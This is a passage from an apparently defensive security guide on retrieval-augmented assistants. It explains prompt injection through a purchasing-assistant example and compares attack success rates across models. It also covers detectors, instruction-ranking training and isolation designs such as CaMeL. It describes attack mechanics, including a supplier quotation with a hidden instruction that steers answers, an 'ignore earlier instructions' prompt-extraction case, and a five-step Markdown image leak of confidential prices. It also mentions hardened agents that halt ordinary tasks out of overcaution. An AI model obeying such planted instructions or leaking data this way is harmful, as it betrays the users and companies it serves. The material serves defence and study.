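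Anomaly detectors flag text that seems out of place. Zou and colleagues tried to detect planted texts by their perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Because the planted texts were fluent, any threshold that caught most of them also caught a large share of genuine ones. Xu and colleagues consider this a general mismatch, since attackers write text that fits the collection while many defences still rely on it standing out.

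TrustRAG, one of the five defences that Zhurekbay and colleagues tested, groups similar passages and removes those that conflict with the other passages or with the model's own knowledge. Comparing passages with each other works only while genuine ones are in the majority, because otherwise the genuine passage is the anomaly. Checking them against the model's knowledge helps little when the model knows nothing about the supplier.

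Tests of any such filter should measure the share of planted documents it removes and the share of genuine documents it removes by mistake. *GuardRAG* (2026), which proposes another filter for retrieved text, measures both, along with the accuracy of the final answers. Some of its tests count retrieval as successful for the attacker only if at least three planted documents reach the top ten. That threshold would miss an attack like CorruptRAG, which relies on a single document.

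**Reranking.** A reranker scores how relevant a chunk is without checking whether it is true. It should remove nonsense that happens to have a suitable embedding, but a fluent false passage about the right pump is still relevant. The closest measurement in the table is the fourth row, for CRAG, a RAG design with a model that rates the quality of retrieved texts. PoisonedRAG succeeded less often there, at 78%, and Zou and colleagues attribute the remaining successes to the relevance of the planted texts. Reranking doesn't assume a particular number of planted chunks, though each one that looks relevant can displace a genuine one. It also adds time to every question.

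RobustRAG divides the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer from each group separately, and combines the answers by voting. A planted passage can then directly influence only the answer from its own group. This protection holds only while the number of planted passages stays below a set limit.

Suppose the application retrieves five chunks and treats each as a separate group. If two state the correct delivery time, one is planted and two are irrelevant, the correct answer wins by two votes to one. Replacing one irrelevant chunk with a planted one produces a tie, and replacing both gives the attacker a majority. Zhang and colleagues found that most questions had fewer than three relevant texts among the top five, so a simple vote like this would often withstand only one planted text, or none.

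Separating the chunks also loses information. An employee who asks which supplier can deliver forty pumps before June needs a comparison of several quotations, which no single quotation contains. If the price is in one chunk and the delivery time in another, there may be no group with enough information to answer a question about both. Voting suits factual questions that several independent sources can answer, and Wikipedia is more likely to provide such sources than a folder of quotations.

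Zhurekbay and colleagues tested five defences: RobustRAG, TrustRAG, question rewording, a prompt that encourages scepticism, and a method in which the model reconciles the retrieved passages with its own knowledge. The defences meaningfully reduced attack success, but some attacks still succeeded against each one in some settings. All five work after the planted text is in the index.

Most defences also address only attackers who choose a fixed set of questions in advance. Xu and colleagues found that 31 of 64 attack papers cover broader attacks, such as influencing answers to a range of future questions about a topic or extracting unknown records, but only 2 of 56 defence papers address them. A defence that performs well on 100 selected questions may do worse when one planted document matches thousands of possible questions.

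A rule about who may supply which fact would probably protect the purchasing assistant better than any of the general methods. The retriever could use only a supplier's own quotation for questions about its prices and delivery times, and the page could label employees' notes as opinions. Then neither a competitor nor a malicious employee could change the reported price of someone else's pump, however many chunks they planted. However, the assistant would also ignore a truthful note saying that a supplier always delivers late. The rule also wouldn't stop a supplier from lying in its own quotation, so the company would need to compare promised delivery dates with its records of past orders.

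## How text in a document comes to steer the model

When an employee asks which supplier can deliver forty pumps before June, the retriever fetches chunks from several quotations, and they all enter the context together. If one chunk contains an instruction to leave out the other offers, it can change what the employee reads about every supplier, even in an application that takes each supplier's prices only from that supplier's quotation. This is prompt injection (LLM01), and it takes effect at boundary 4, where retrieved text joins the developers' instructions.

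### One sequence of tokens

The context assembler is ordinary software that joins the system prompt, the conversation, the retrieved chunks and the new question end to end. Ramakrishnan and Balaji (2025) note in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* that RAG systems often join the system prompt and the retrieved text without a clear separation. Developers of conversational models provide some separation by reserving special tokens, called role markers, that show where the system prompt, a user's message or a tool result begins. But these markers are tokens in the same sequence as everything else.

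The model receives a single list of tokens x₁, …, xₙ and calculates a probability for every possible next token, p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). The software around it picks one of these tokens, adds it to the list and runs the model again. Tokens from a sentence in a supplier's document enter this calculation in the same way as tokens from the system prompt.

Role markers affect the result because the model saw many examples of them in training, and training favoured responses that followed the system prompt over conflicting text elsewhere. The model therefore tends to follow the system prompt, but the strength of this tendency varies with the wording of the conflicting text. No part of the software checks where an instruction came from before the model acts on it. The application can strictly control the use of the markers themselves. If an uploaded file contains text that looks like a role marker,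 the application can encode it as ordinary characters, so that a supplier can't forge the start of a system prompt. A hostile sentence may still work without a forged marker.

RAG is useful only because the chunks change the response, so making the model ignore them isn't an option. The model has to let "delivery within four weeks" affect the answer and keep "recommend this offer" from affecting it, although both reach it through the chunks.

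### Why the repair for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Shostack's comparison with SQL injection helps show what is missing. Suppose an application pastes a supplier's name from a web form into a database command. Someone who types SQL into the form can then change the command. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command with a placeholder for the name, and sending the name separately as a value. The database takes the command's structure only from the first part, so it treats any SQL in the name as text to search for.

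In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that comparing the two is dangerous because it suggests that prompt injection can be fixed in a similar way. A database handles instructions and data differently, and parameterised queries enforce that difference. An LLM only predicts the next token, so it has no such difference to enforce. He thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

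The comparison with SQL also fails because English, unlike SQL, has no grammar that settles what counts as a command. Suppose a supplier's quotation includes the instruction "Quote reference 4471 on every order". The assistant should report the instruction, and if an employee asks for a draft order that follows the supplier's terms, it should also carry it out. Whether the model should follow a sentence depends on who wrote it, what the employee asked for and what would happen if it did, and the model can't tell any of this from the sentence alone.

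David C prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy, a program that an outsider tricks into using its greater authority on the outsider's behalf. Developers can fix ordinary confused deputies, but he calls LLMs "inherently confusable" and advises limiting the harm a confused model can do. He writes that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for an LLM.

### Direct and indirect injection

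In direct prompt injection, the user types the hostile instruction. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* gives an early example. Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its hidden instructions by telling it to ignore its earlier instructions and asking what was at the beginning of the document.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, of which the supplier's hostile sentence is an example. The paper demonstrated it on Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications built with GPT-4. An attacker could leave the text on a web page or in a document for retrieval to find, send it in an email that an assistant processes, or trick a user into pasting it. A short instruction could also tell the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere. The paper gave individual examples and did not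 measure how often the attacks worked.

Direct and indirect injection can cross the same boundary. A buyer uses boundary 3 both to type an instruction and to attach a PDF that a supplier emailed, but a hostile sentence in the PDF is indirect injection because the buyer didn't write it. The supplier never sees the response, but its sentence can influence it, because the application puts that sentence in the same context as documents that the buyer has permission to open and the supplier doesn't.

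A model's resistance to attacks typed into the chat is weak evidence that it will resist attacks placed in a document. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), attacks on GPT-5.6 seldom succeeded through the chat but succeeded more often through tools and outside content. A company that tests its assistant only by typing attacks into the chat would therefore miss much of the risk from uploaded files.

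### What an obeyed instruction can change

The most direct effect of an instruction in a document is a change in the model's answer. Greshake and colleagues list wrong summaries, hidden sources and undisclosed advertising as possible results. An instruction in one supplier's quotation can also make the model report a competitor's delivery time as 13 weeks when the competitor's quotation lists three. An employee who opens the competitor's quotation will notice the error, so checking the cited page helps more against this attack than against a supplier that lies about its own pumps.

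Omissions are harder to notice because there is no citation to check. The application could list, beside each answer, the suppliers whose chunks were in the context. It should take this list from the retriever's records, since a hostile instruction could alter any list the model writes.

An attacker can also use an instruction to extract hidden context (LLM08), as in Liu's case. The attacker can't be sure the result is genuine, because a model may invent a plausible system prompt. Getting the same wording in several separate conversations is better evidence. Before displaying a response, the application can check whether it repeats passages of the system prompt, but this check won't detect a translation or a paraphrase. Keeping secrets out of the prompt protects them without relying on detection.

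The supplier can't see what its instruction extracts, so it would need to get the information out through the response. For instance, it might have the model put another supplier's confidential price in a link. Whether the price then leaves the company depends on what other software does with the response. Greshake and colleagues also describe instructions that make the model persuade users to disclose information themselves, which requires only a conversation.

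Finally, an instruction can keep steering the model after it has answered. It may do so for the rest of a conversation if the application resends the earlier chunks or responses with each new question. Some applications also have a memory, a store of notes that the model writes and the application adds to later contexts. Greshake and colleagues describe attacks that persist between sessions because the model copies the injected instruction into such a store. If several applications share the memory, the instruction can spread to them too.

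Suppose the purchasing assistant had a memory and stored the note "this buyer prefers the supplier with the hostile quotation". The note would affect future answers even when retrieval didn't select that supplier's chunks, and deleting the quotation from the index wouldn't remove it. OWASP's *Input threats* advises logging each memory write with its source, its author, the time and a hash of the content, so that investigators can trace a bad note. The company could also let the model store only a few fixed settings, such as a preferred currency, or ask the employee to approve each note. Allowing only fixed settings would make the memory much less useful, and employees who see many requests may approve them without reading.

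### How often attacks succeed

Developers report results in system cards, which are published accounts of a model's testing, but the level of detail varies. VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents and found that Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 in four settings and varied the number of attempts in three of them. OpenAI gave one score for GPT-5.5, based on known attacks on its connectors to other services. Google published no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models, and Meta's entry for its Llama models was AgentDojo, a public set of 97 tasks for agents.

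The table's results for two older Claude models come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and a VentureBeat article. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 uses the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark. Anthropic built the benchmark with government institutes, other developers and Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models by attacking them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes results for many developers' models and keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the tracker's injection figures. *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, described below the table, is the source closest to document work.

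| Model | Setting | Attempts allowed | Success rate | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | "Very strong" attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5 | IPI benchmark (coding, computer use, tools) | 1 / 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% | Anthropic |
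| GPT-5.6 Sol | IPI benchmark | 1 / 15 | 3.1% / 20.0% | Anthropic |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's tracker | 15 | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (open) | Gray Swan's tracker | 15 | 94.3% | iAfrica |

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) used synthetic files to test attacks on compliance documents that LLMs generate. Its success rates are averages over the attacks, so they aren't directly comparable to the many-attempt figures. Attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8% against the much older GPT-4o, and 89.7% against Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Sonnet 5 almost never obeyed instructions to override its task (0%) or exfiltrate data (2%), so it must have been considerably more vulnerable to some other kind of attack to average 10.7%.

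The number of attempts matters because an attacker needs only one success. If every attempt had the same chance p of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For Opus 4.5, with p = 4.7%, the formula gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured rates were lower, at 33.6% and 63%, because attacks succeeded early in some test scenarios and failed on every attempt in others.

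Anthropic's coding test of Opus 5 shows the same pattern. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Only 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, about 45 out of 8,000, but they broke 13 of the scenarios. If every attempt had had the same chance of success, Shade would have broken about 27. A company that quotes only the 0.56% understates what a persistent attacker can do.

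For the purchasing company, the relevant success rate depends on the attacker. A malicious employee can test many wordings and stop when one works, so a many-attempt rate fits better. OWASP recommends rate limits partly because they slow this kind of testing. An outside supplier can't see whether its sentence worked, so its case is closer to the one-attempt rate. But one quotation may enter the context of many answers, and the model's output varies between runs. At a success rate of 0.2%, a chunk that reached 1,000 answers would affect two of them on average.

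These percentages also depend on what the testers counted as a success. Most of the tests involve agents, programs in which the model calls tools to complete a task, and an attack succeeds if the agent takes a harmful action. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a competition with 464 participants and over 271,000 attempts, which also required attacks to meet rules about staying concealed. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across 13 models. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for agents, an LLM judged 19.6% of the attacked runs compromised, while fixed checks counted 15.4%. The purchasing assistant has no tools, and a subtly biased recommendation might not count as a success in any of these tests.

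Comparisons between developers need similar care. Claude led on the IPI benchmark, which Anthropic helped to build. Anthropic tested Claude without added safeguards and the other models through their public services, which may include safeguards, so this difference doesn't explain Claude's lead. In Gray Swan's later tracker, two Gemini 4 models came first and Anthropic's were close behind. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns about its own results from Shade because Gray Swan had trained the attacker against Claude models and replayed tasks recorded with one model on a different one, which can behave unexpectedly when it takes over halfway.

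How often a model obeys attacks in one setting doesn't reliably predict how often it will in another. Claude Mythos 5 obeyed 0.45% of the attacks in Anthropic's coding test and 29.7% in its browser test, both without added safeguards. Newer models aren't always safer. *INFUSE* measured rates of 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the small GPT-5-Nano. The small model's low rate may partly reflect an inability to carry out the attacker's task, but the benchmark's average doesn't show whether it does.

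### Marking untrusted text

Since the model receives everything in one sequence, developers can at least make the untrusted parts easier to recognise. The context assembler puts a label before and after each chunk, and the system prompt identifies text between the labels as reference material that may contain hostile instructions. The assembler should use a label that an uploader can't predict, such as a random string for each request. Otherwise, a supplier could write the closing label into its quotation. Microsoft's version, spotlighting, can also change the text, for example by inserting a special character between words. Hines and colleagues (2024), who developed it, reported that it reduced the attack success rate from above 50% to below 2% in their tests, with little effect on ordinary tasks.

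Ramakrishnan and Balaji tested marking as one of three layers of defense. They ran 847 attacks on RAG applications with seven models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, and used 500 harmless contexts to check for false alarms.

| Defences in use | Attack success | Harmless contexts flagged | Performance on ordinary tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 73.2% | 0% | 100% |
| Filter on retrieved text | 41.0% | 8.2% | 97.1% |
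| Filter and marking | 23.4% | 6.4% | 95.8% |
| Filter, marking and a check of the response | 8.7% | 5.7% | 94.3% |

Marking nearly halved the number of attacks that got past the filter and had few drawbacks, mainly a longer prompt. The performance figures come partly from general knowledge tests, so they may not reflect how the labels affect answers drawn from a long price table. Inserting characters between words could also make part numbers harder to read correctly.

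The tested models are old, and the attacks were fixed in advance. Nasr and colleagues (2025), whom Anthropic cites on this point, found that published defences often do much worse against attackers who adapt to them. Marking also doesn't fix the basic weakness, because the labels, like the role markers, work only to the extent that the model has learned to follow them.

### Training models to rank instructions by source

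A developer can strengthen the model's learned priorities among instructions by training it on examples where those instructions conflict. For example, the system prompt might specify a neutral comparison while a retrieved document contains an instruction to make a recommendation. Training rewards the response that gives the neutral comparison. Over many examples, the model should learn to prioritize the system prompt over the user, and both over text in documents and tool results.

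The examples need hostile instructions, which increasingly come from other models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes training an automated attacker through self-play and using the weaknesses it finds to make later models more robust. OpenAI says its latest models had already saturated the commonly used tests. In Anthropic's figures for the coding test, attack success fell from 7.03% for Opus 4.8 to 0.56% for Opus 5, though the figures don't show what mixture of training produced the improvement.

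Training a model on more attacks doesn't necessarily make it better at resisting new ones. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at three universities with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. An attack tool called PISmith found 7,132 working attacks, and another, RL-Hammer, found 4,282. The researchers trained a version of the model on each collection, then tried three new attacks on 40 tasks in which the original model had been easy to hijack. Under the most successful attack, the version trained on the larger collection was hijacked in 19 tasks, and the other version in 11. Forty tasks is a small test, but the larger collection gave the worse result in three of four set-ups. The researchers think the tools kept rewording a few tricks, so the model learned to resist those tricks and little else.

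PIPETTE rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the model to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. Ready-made attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers that rewrote their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 weak tasks.

Training of this kind can make a model too cautious. Help Net Security notes that agents hardened by standard methods may learn to stop whenever data looks suspicious, which stops the user's task as well as the attack. PIPETTE avoided this. The hardened Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.86% before hardening. If the purchasing assistant were too cautious, it might refuse to summarise a quotation because the document contains ordering instructions.

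A company that rents a model can't retrain it, but it can choose one that resists prompt injection and repeat its own tests after each update. Ranking instructions by source also doesn't help when a document gives a false delivery time, because a delivery time isn't an instruction.

### Detectors before and after the model

A detector is separate software that looks for injected instructions, usually before the model reads the text. Ramakrishnan and Balaji's filter compares the embedding of a passage p with a set R of harmless passages and a set A of known attacks. Its score is α·d(p, R) − β·d(p, A), where d is the distance to the nearest member of the set and α and β are adjustable weights. A passage scores high when it is far from the harmless passages and close to a known attack. The filter also looks for suspicious phrases.

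On its own, the filter reduced attack success from 73.2% to 41.0%. It cut successes by 78% for obvious attacks but only 42% for sophisticated ones. It also flagged 8.2% of the harmless contexts. If one retrieval in 10,000 contained an attack, the filter would raise about 820 false alarms for each real attack, and it might miss the real one. Many false alarms came from legitimate text that reads like instructions, such as pump manuals and other technical documentation. David C is wary of lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker can endlessly reword an instruction to get past them.

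Detectors in current products are better but still incomplete. Anthropic's detectors, which it calls probes, cut the share of successful attempts in the coding test of Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18% and the number of broken scenarios from 13 to 4. VentureBeat reports that for Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, the success rate by the 200th attempt was 78.6% without safeguards and still 57.1% with them.

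How much usefulness an application loses depends on what it does with a flagged passage. PromptGuard, the classifier that struggled with hidden text in PDFs, discards the entire email or document containing the passage. Under one attack on Qwen3-4B, it blocked slightly more attempts than PIPETTE did, but the agent completed only 16.19% of the users' tasks because the data it needed was gone. If the purchasing assistant worked this way, it would omit an offer from the comparison whenever the quotation was flagged, rightly or wrongly. If the application told the employee that it had withheld a quotation, they could at least open the original.

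A detector can also check the model's response. In Ramakrishnan and Balaji's test, this reduced attack success from 23.4% to 8.7% and added about 45 milliseconds. It also reduced false alarms, because the detector could examine what the model had done with a suspicious passage. Such a check could easily miss a subtle change of recommendation, because the response looks like an ordinary answer.

Anthropic's auto mode combines both positions. Probes inspect incoming text, and a classifier blocks dangerous tool calls. In Anthropic's browser test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 3.70% of attempts without safeguards and in none of 1,290 with auto mode. Anthropic says the two layers fail independently, which would mean that if one missed 20% of attacks and the other 10%, both would miss 2%. But an instruction that one layer misses may also be missed by the other, and zero successful attacks can't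 show whether the failures are related. The classifier also has nothing to block in the basic purchasing assistant, which makes no tool calls.

### Designs that keep documents from choosing actions

The remaining approach follows OWASP's advice to design the software on the assumption that the model will sometimes be fooled. David C repeats a simple rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from a party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. If the context includes a supplier's chunk, the model should be able to do only what the supplier could do. An assistant that followed this rule strictly could never send email while answering from quotations, although employees might want it to.

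CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) at Google and ETH Zurich, is less restrictive. Suppose the assistant can send email, and an employee asks it to send the warehouse the delivery date from a supplier's quotation.

1. One model reads only the employee's request and writes a short program: find the quotation, extract the delivery date, send it to the warehouse.
2. A second model, which can't call tools, reads the quotation and returns the date.
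3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps a record of where each value came from.
4. Before the email goes out, the software checks the recipient and the contents against the company's rules.

A hostile sentence in the quotation reaches only the second model. It can make that model return the wrong date, but it can't add a step or a recipient, because the program existed before any model read the quotation. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo with this protection, compared with 84% for an undefended system. CaMeL has trouble with tasks whose next step depends on a document's contents, such as "do what this email asks". Someone must also write the rules, and if they often require an employee's approval, people may stop reading the requests.

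Microsoft's FIDES, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* mentions alongside spotlighting, uses information-flow control for the same purpose. It labels each piece of data by how trusted its source is, and anything derived from untrusted data inherits the low label. FIDES can then block actions that depend on such data without anyone having to recognise the attack. But because the label spreads to every later result, it can block harmless actions too.

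These designs mainly protect actions, but the basic purchasing assistant only writes answers. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) describe a pattern that suits the comparison of forty pumps. The application gives the model each quotation separately and accepts only fixed fields in return, such as a price, a currency and a delivery time in weeks. Ordinary code then sorts the results. An instruction in one supplier's quotation can't affect how the model processes the others, so it can't remove a competitor or change a competitor's delivery time.

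The separation requires one model call per quotation, and it drops whatever doesn't fit the fields, such as a discount that applies only if the buyer also orders valves. A free-text field would keep such conditions, but if a model then reads that field to write the final answer, a hostile sentence in it enters a shared context again. The company could instead print the supplier's conditions word for word beside the sorted table, where the employee can read them without a model in between.

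## What the response can set off

After the model answers the question about forty pumps, the web server sends the text across boundary 5 to the employee's browser. A supplier's quotation may have shaped that text, and a browser acts on some kinds of text instead of displaying them. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, the older version of what is now LLM10, therefore advises developers to treat the model like any other user and to validate its responses before passing them on. If a response isn't checked, anyone who can influence the model's input can indirectly use the next component's functions.

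### What each sink does with text

Many sinks accept commands and ordinary text in the same input. Encoding rewrites the characters that have a special meaning so that the sink treats them as ordinary text. For example, a browser interprets a less-than sign as the possible start of an HTML tag. If the web server replaces the sign with its HTML code, the browser displays it as text.

| Sink | Output that becomes active | Encoding or restriction |
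| --- | --- | --- |
| Browser | HTML tags and scripts | HTML encoding |
| Markdown renderer | Images, links and embedded HTML | No embedded HTML; limits on image and link addresses |
| Terminal | Control codes that move the cursor or hide text | Removal of control codes |
| Database | SQL inside a value, or a whole query | Parameters for values; fixed queries and a read-only account |
| Spreadsheet | Cells that begin like a formula | Cells stored as text |
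| Shell | Characters that start a second command | No shell; a fixed program with separate arguments |
| Tool call | A function name and its arguments | A permission check outside the model |

If the web server inserts a response into the page without encoding it, any script in the response runs with the employee's login. This is called cross-site scripting (XSS), and the script could open any quotation that the employee can. HTML encoding prevents XSS but doesn't protect a shell or a database, so the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends encoding output for the place where it will be used. The purchasing application should also encode a response every time it is displayed, because a developer may later open the conversation log in another web page.

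Many assistants display an answer while the model is still writing it, and a filter that checks each fragment separately may miss a tag that is split between fragments. Willison (2025) describes a bug of this kind in GitLab's assistant, where the streaming display could bypass the XSS filter. The server can avoid this by encoding every fragment and adding formatting only once a piece of markup is complete.

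Markdown is a notation for headings, tables, links and images, which a renderer converts to HTML. Employees want the tables, so the application can't encode the whole response. It can allow headings, lists and tables, refuse embedded HTML, and treat images and links separately.

Terminals, the text windows in which developers type commands, interpret ANSI escape codes. According to MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses, these codes can move the cursor, clear the screen, create fake prompts and, on some terminals, run code. Embrace The Red's *Terminal DiLLMa*, a post on a security researcher's blog, discusses how LLMs can produce them. In Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025), testers found that version 0.2.76 of Claude Code did not filter them from tool descriptions or tool output, though later versions may differ. The purchasing assistant has no terminal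 interface, but if a developer prints its log in a terminal, the terminal may interpret any escape codes in the log.

Parameterised queries protect a database only when the model supplies a value. If the model writes the whole query, an attacker can influence the command. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a user asks a chat assistant to delete every table, and the application runs the query the model writes. A safer application lets the model choose from a few fixed queries and connects through an account that can only read the tables it needs.

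When an employee exports the pump comparison to a spreadsheet, the spreadsheet program treats any cell that begins with an equals sign as a formula. Some programs do the same for a plus, a minus or an at sign. A formula can copy other cells into a link or, in some programs, contact an outside server. A native spreadsheet file can store each cell explicitly as text. The CSV format has no cell types, so developers often put an apostrophe before suspicious cells. The apostrophe can also turn a discount of −5% into text that the spreadsheet can't use in calculations.

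A shell runs commands written as text. If the application pastes a file name from the response into a shell command, the name could end that command and begin another. Starting the program directly, without a shell, and passing the name as a separate argument avoids this. The application must still check that the name doesn't lead outside the intended folder, the same check it makes when it unpacks an archive.

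### How an image leaks data without a click

An image in an answer can send confidential information to a hostile supplier. At the level of mechanism, the leak works like this:

1. The retriever puts the hostile quotation and a competitor's confidential quotation into the same context.
2. The model follows an instruction in the hostile quotation and adds an image to its answer. The image's address names a server that the supplier controls and includes the competitor's price.
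3. The web server sends the answer, and the renderer turns the markup into an image element.
4. The browser requests the image, sending the whole address to the supplier's server.
5. That server records the address in its log. It can return a transparent image one pixel wide, so the employee notices nothing.

The user doesn't have to click anything, because browsers fetch images when they display a page. The request carries the data, so the leak occurs even if no image comes back. PromptArmor, a security company, describes a case where financial figures from a user's uploaded file reached an attacker's server log this way. Permission filters don't prevent the leak in the pump example, because the employee is entitled to see both quotations.

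Messaging apps create a similar risk with ordinary links. Many fetch a linked page to show a preview, so a link in an assistant's message can leak data before anyone opens it, as PromptArmor found with agents used through chat apps. Willison (2024) notes that an application posting to Slack can turn off previews for its messages. If the purchasing company moved its assistant into a chat app, it would have to check this setting, because the restrictions on its own web page would no longer apply.

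### Blocking the request

In *Data exfiltration via Markdown image tags*, Archestra, which sells AI security software, says that controls inside the model don't fix this leak. The application or the browser has to block the image request.

| Control | What it prevents | What can still leak | What users lose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block remote images | All automatic image requests to outside servers | Data in links that someone clicks | Pictures from outside sites |
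| Allow-list in the application | Requests that start at an unlisted domain | Data that a listed domain forwards or stores | Pictures from unlisted sites |
| Content security policy | Requests from the browser to unlisted domains, including after a redirect | Data that a listed domain's server forwards or stores | Pictures from unlisted sites |
| Restricted proxy | Direct requests from the browser | Data in any part of the address that the proxy passes on | Pictures that need the removed parts of their address |

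A web server can send a content security policy (CSP) with a page, listing the domains from which the browser may load images, scripts and other resources. The browser enforces it even when the application's own filter misses something. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Microsoft used a CSP to fix the image leak in Bing Chat in May 2023. Developers still omit CSPs. For example, veganmosfet (2025) built a RAG chatbot with Dify, a toolkit for LLM applications, and found that its web page could load images from any domain.

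An allowed domain that redirects requests can defeat an allow-list. The application approves the image's address because it points to a trusted site, but that site then redirects the browser to the attacker's server with the data still attached. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives this as a reason why checking the first domain isn't enough. A CSP does better because the browser also checks the destination of each redirect.

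But a CSP can't control requests that the trusted site's server makes. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot where the policy trusted Bing, so an attacker could send the data out through Bing. The Next Web reports that Microsoft fixed it before any known misuse. A trusted site can also store the data for an attacker to collect. Willison traces a leak from the email assistant Superhuman to a policy that allowed images from Google's documents domain, where Google Forms saves data that arrives in a request. He also reports that the browser's default allow-list in Google's coding tool Antigravity included a site built to log incoming requests. A domain's reputation is therefore weak evidence that it is safe to list. Whoever maintains the list has to check whether the domain forwards requests or lets outsiders read what it receives.

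A proxy is a server that fetches the image on the browser's behalf. An unrestricted proxy still sends the attacker's server the address and the data in it. Archestra recommends a proxy that strips the query string (the part of an address after a question mark), blocks redirects and fetches only from listed domains. The domain list is important because an attacker can put data in other parts of the address. The proxy shouldn't be able to reach the company's internal systems, or an attacker could use an address to make it send requests to them.

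OpenAI checks the complete address instead of the domain. ChatGPT's software loads an address automatically only if an independent web crawler has already found it in public, since such an address is unlikely to contain private information from a user's conversation. For any other address, the software tells the agent to try elsewhere or shows the user a warning. Embrace The Red calls this a significant improvement but says the choice between public addresses can still reveal a little information. Refusing to load the same address repeatedly in one session would reduce this further. The blog also warns that every product has to adopt the protection. OpenAI's macOS and iOS apps lacked an earlier version.

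Blocking remote images only slightly limits the purchasing assistant. The parser can save pictures from the quotations on the company's own server, and a CSP can limit the browser to that server. An employee would still see a drawing of a pump from a quotation, but not a picture that exists only on a manufacturer's website.

### Links, source names and citations

Employees act on responses too, so an attacker can try to deceive them without any active markup. If the assistant's answer includes a link labelled "Confirm your purchasing account", an employee sees it on the company's own page and may trust it more than the same link in an email. Expert Insights' *ChatGPT Can Be Tricked Into Delivering Phishing Links From Any Web Page* (2026) describes research in which links from a summarised page remained clickable in ChatGPT's reply. The Hacker News (2026) adds that the reply could also contain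 false account alerts and QR codes. An employee would probably scan a QR code with a phone, which the company's browser settings don't protect.

A clicked link can leak data in its address just as an image can, and restrictions on images don't affect links. The purchasing application could create links only from its own records, for example to a stored quotation, and print any other address as plain text. Employees would then have to copy a manufacturer's address by hand. A warning before each outside link would be more convenient, but OpenAI cautions that frequent false alarms can train people to click through warnings.

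If the model writes citations itself, an instruction in a supplier's quotation can make it credit the supplier's claim to an internal audit or attribute a false delivery time to a competitor. The application can prevent invented sources by having the model give only a chunk number. Ordinary software then checks that the chunk was in the context and prints the document's name, page and uploader from the index. Showing the uploader matters because suppliers choose their own file names, and one could name its quotation "Approved supplier list".

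A real source may still not support the sentence that cites it. Software can compare the figures and add a warning if, for example, the answer is 4 weeks but the only figure in the cited chunk is 14. It would also need to convert units, or it would wrongly flag "four weeks" beside "28 days". The page could also show the cited passage next to the answer, so the employee doesn't have to open a six-page PDF.

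Evidence suggests that people seldom open sources. In March 2025 browsing data from 900 American adults, the Pew Research Center (2025) found that users clicked a link in Google's AI summary on 1% of visits to results pages that included one. Buyers ordering forty pumps might check more often, since many web searches matter less. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding and colleagues (2025) found that adding citations increased people's trust in answers even when the citations were random. Trust was lower when participants checked the citations, though people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check. An attacker may therefore benefit from a citation even if the cited page contradicts the answer.

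### When a response becomes an action

A model can send an email or edit a record only through the application. It writes the name of a function and the values to use in an agreed format, and the application runs the function with those values. This tool call crosses boundary 6. A format check can confirm that a new bank account number has the right length, but not that anyone wanted the change.

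OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* attributes this risk (now LLM03) to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy, and Infosecurity Magazine reports the same three causes for the 2026 edition. The category applies whatever made the model go wrong, including an ordinary error or an injected instruction.

If a hostile quotation makes the basic purchasing assistant display a false account number for a competitor, someone still has to copy that number into the accounting system, where the company's usual checks apply. Suppose the company then adds a tool for updating supplier records because buyers want to correct contact names.

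| Cause | Assistant with the new tool | Narrower design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Excessive functionality | The tool can edit every field, including bank details | The tool can edit only contact names |
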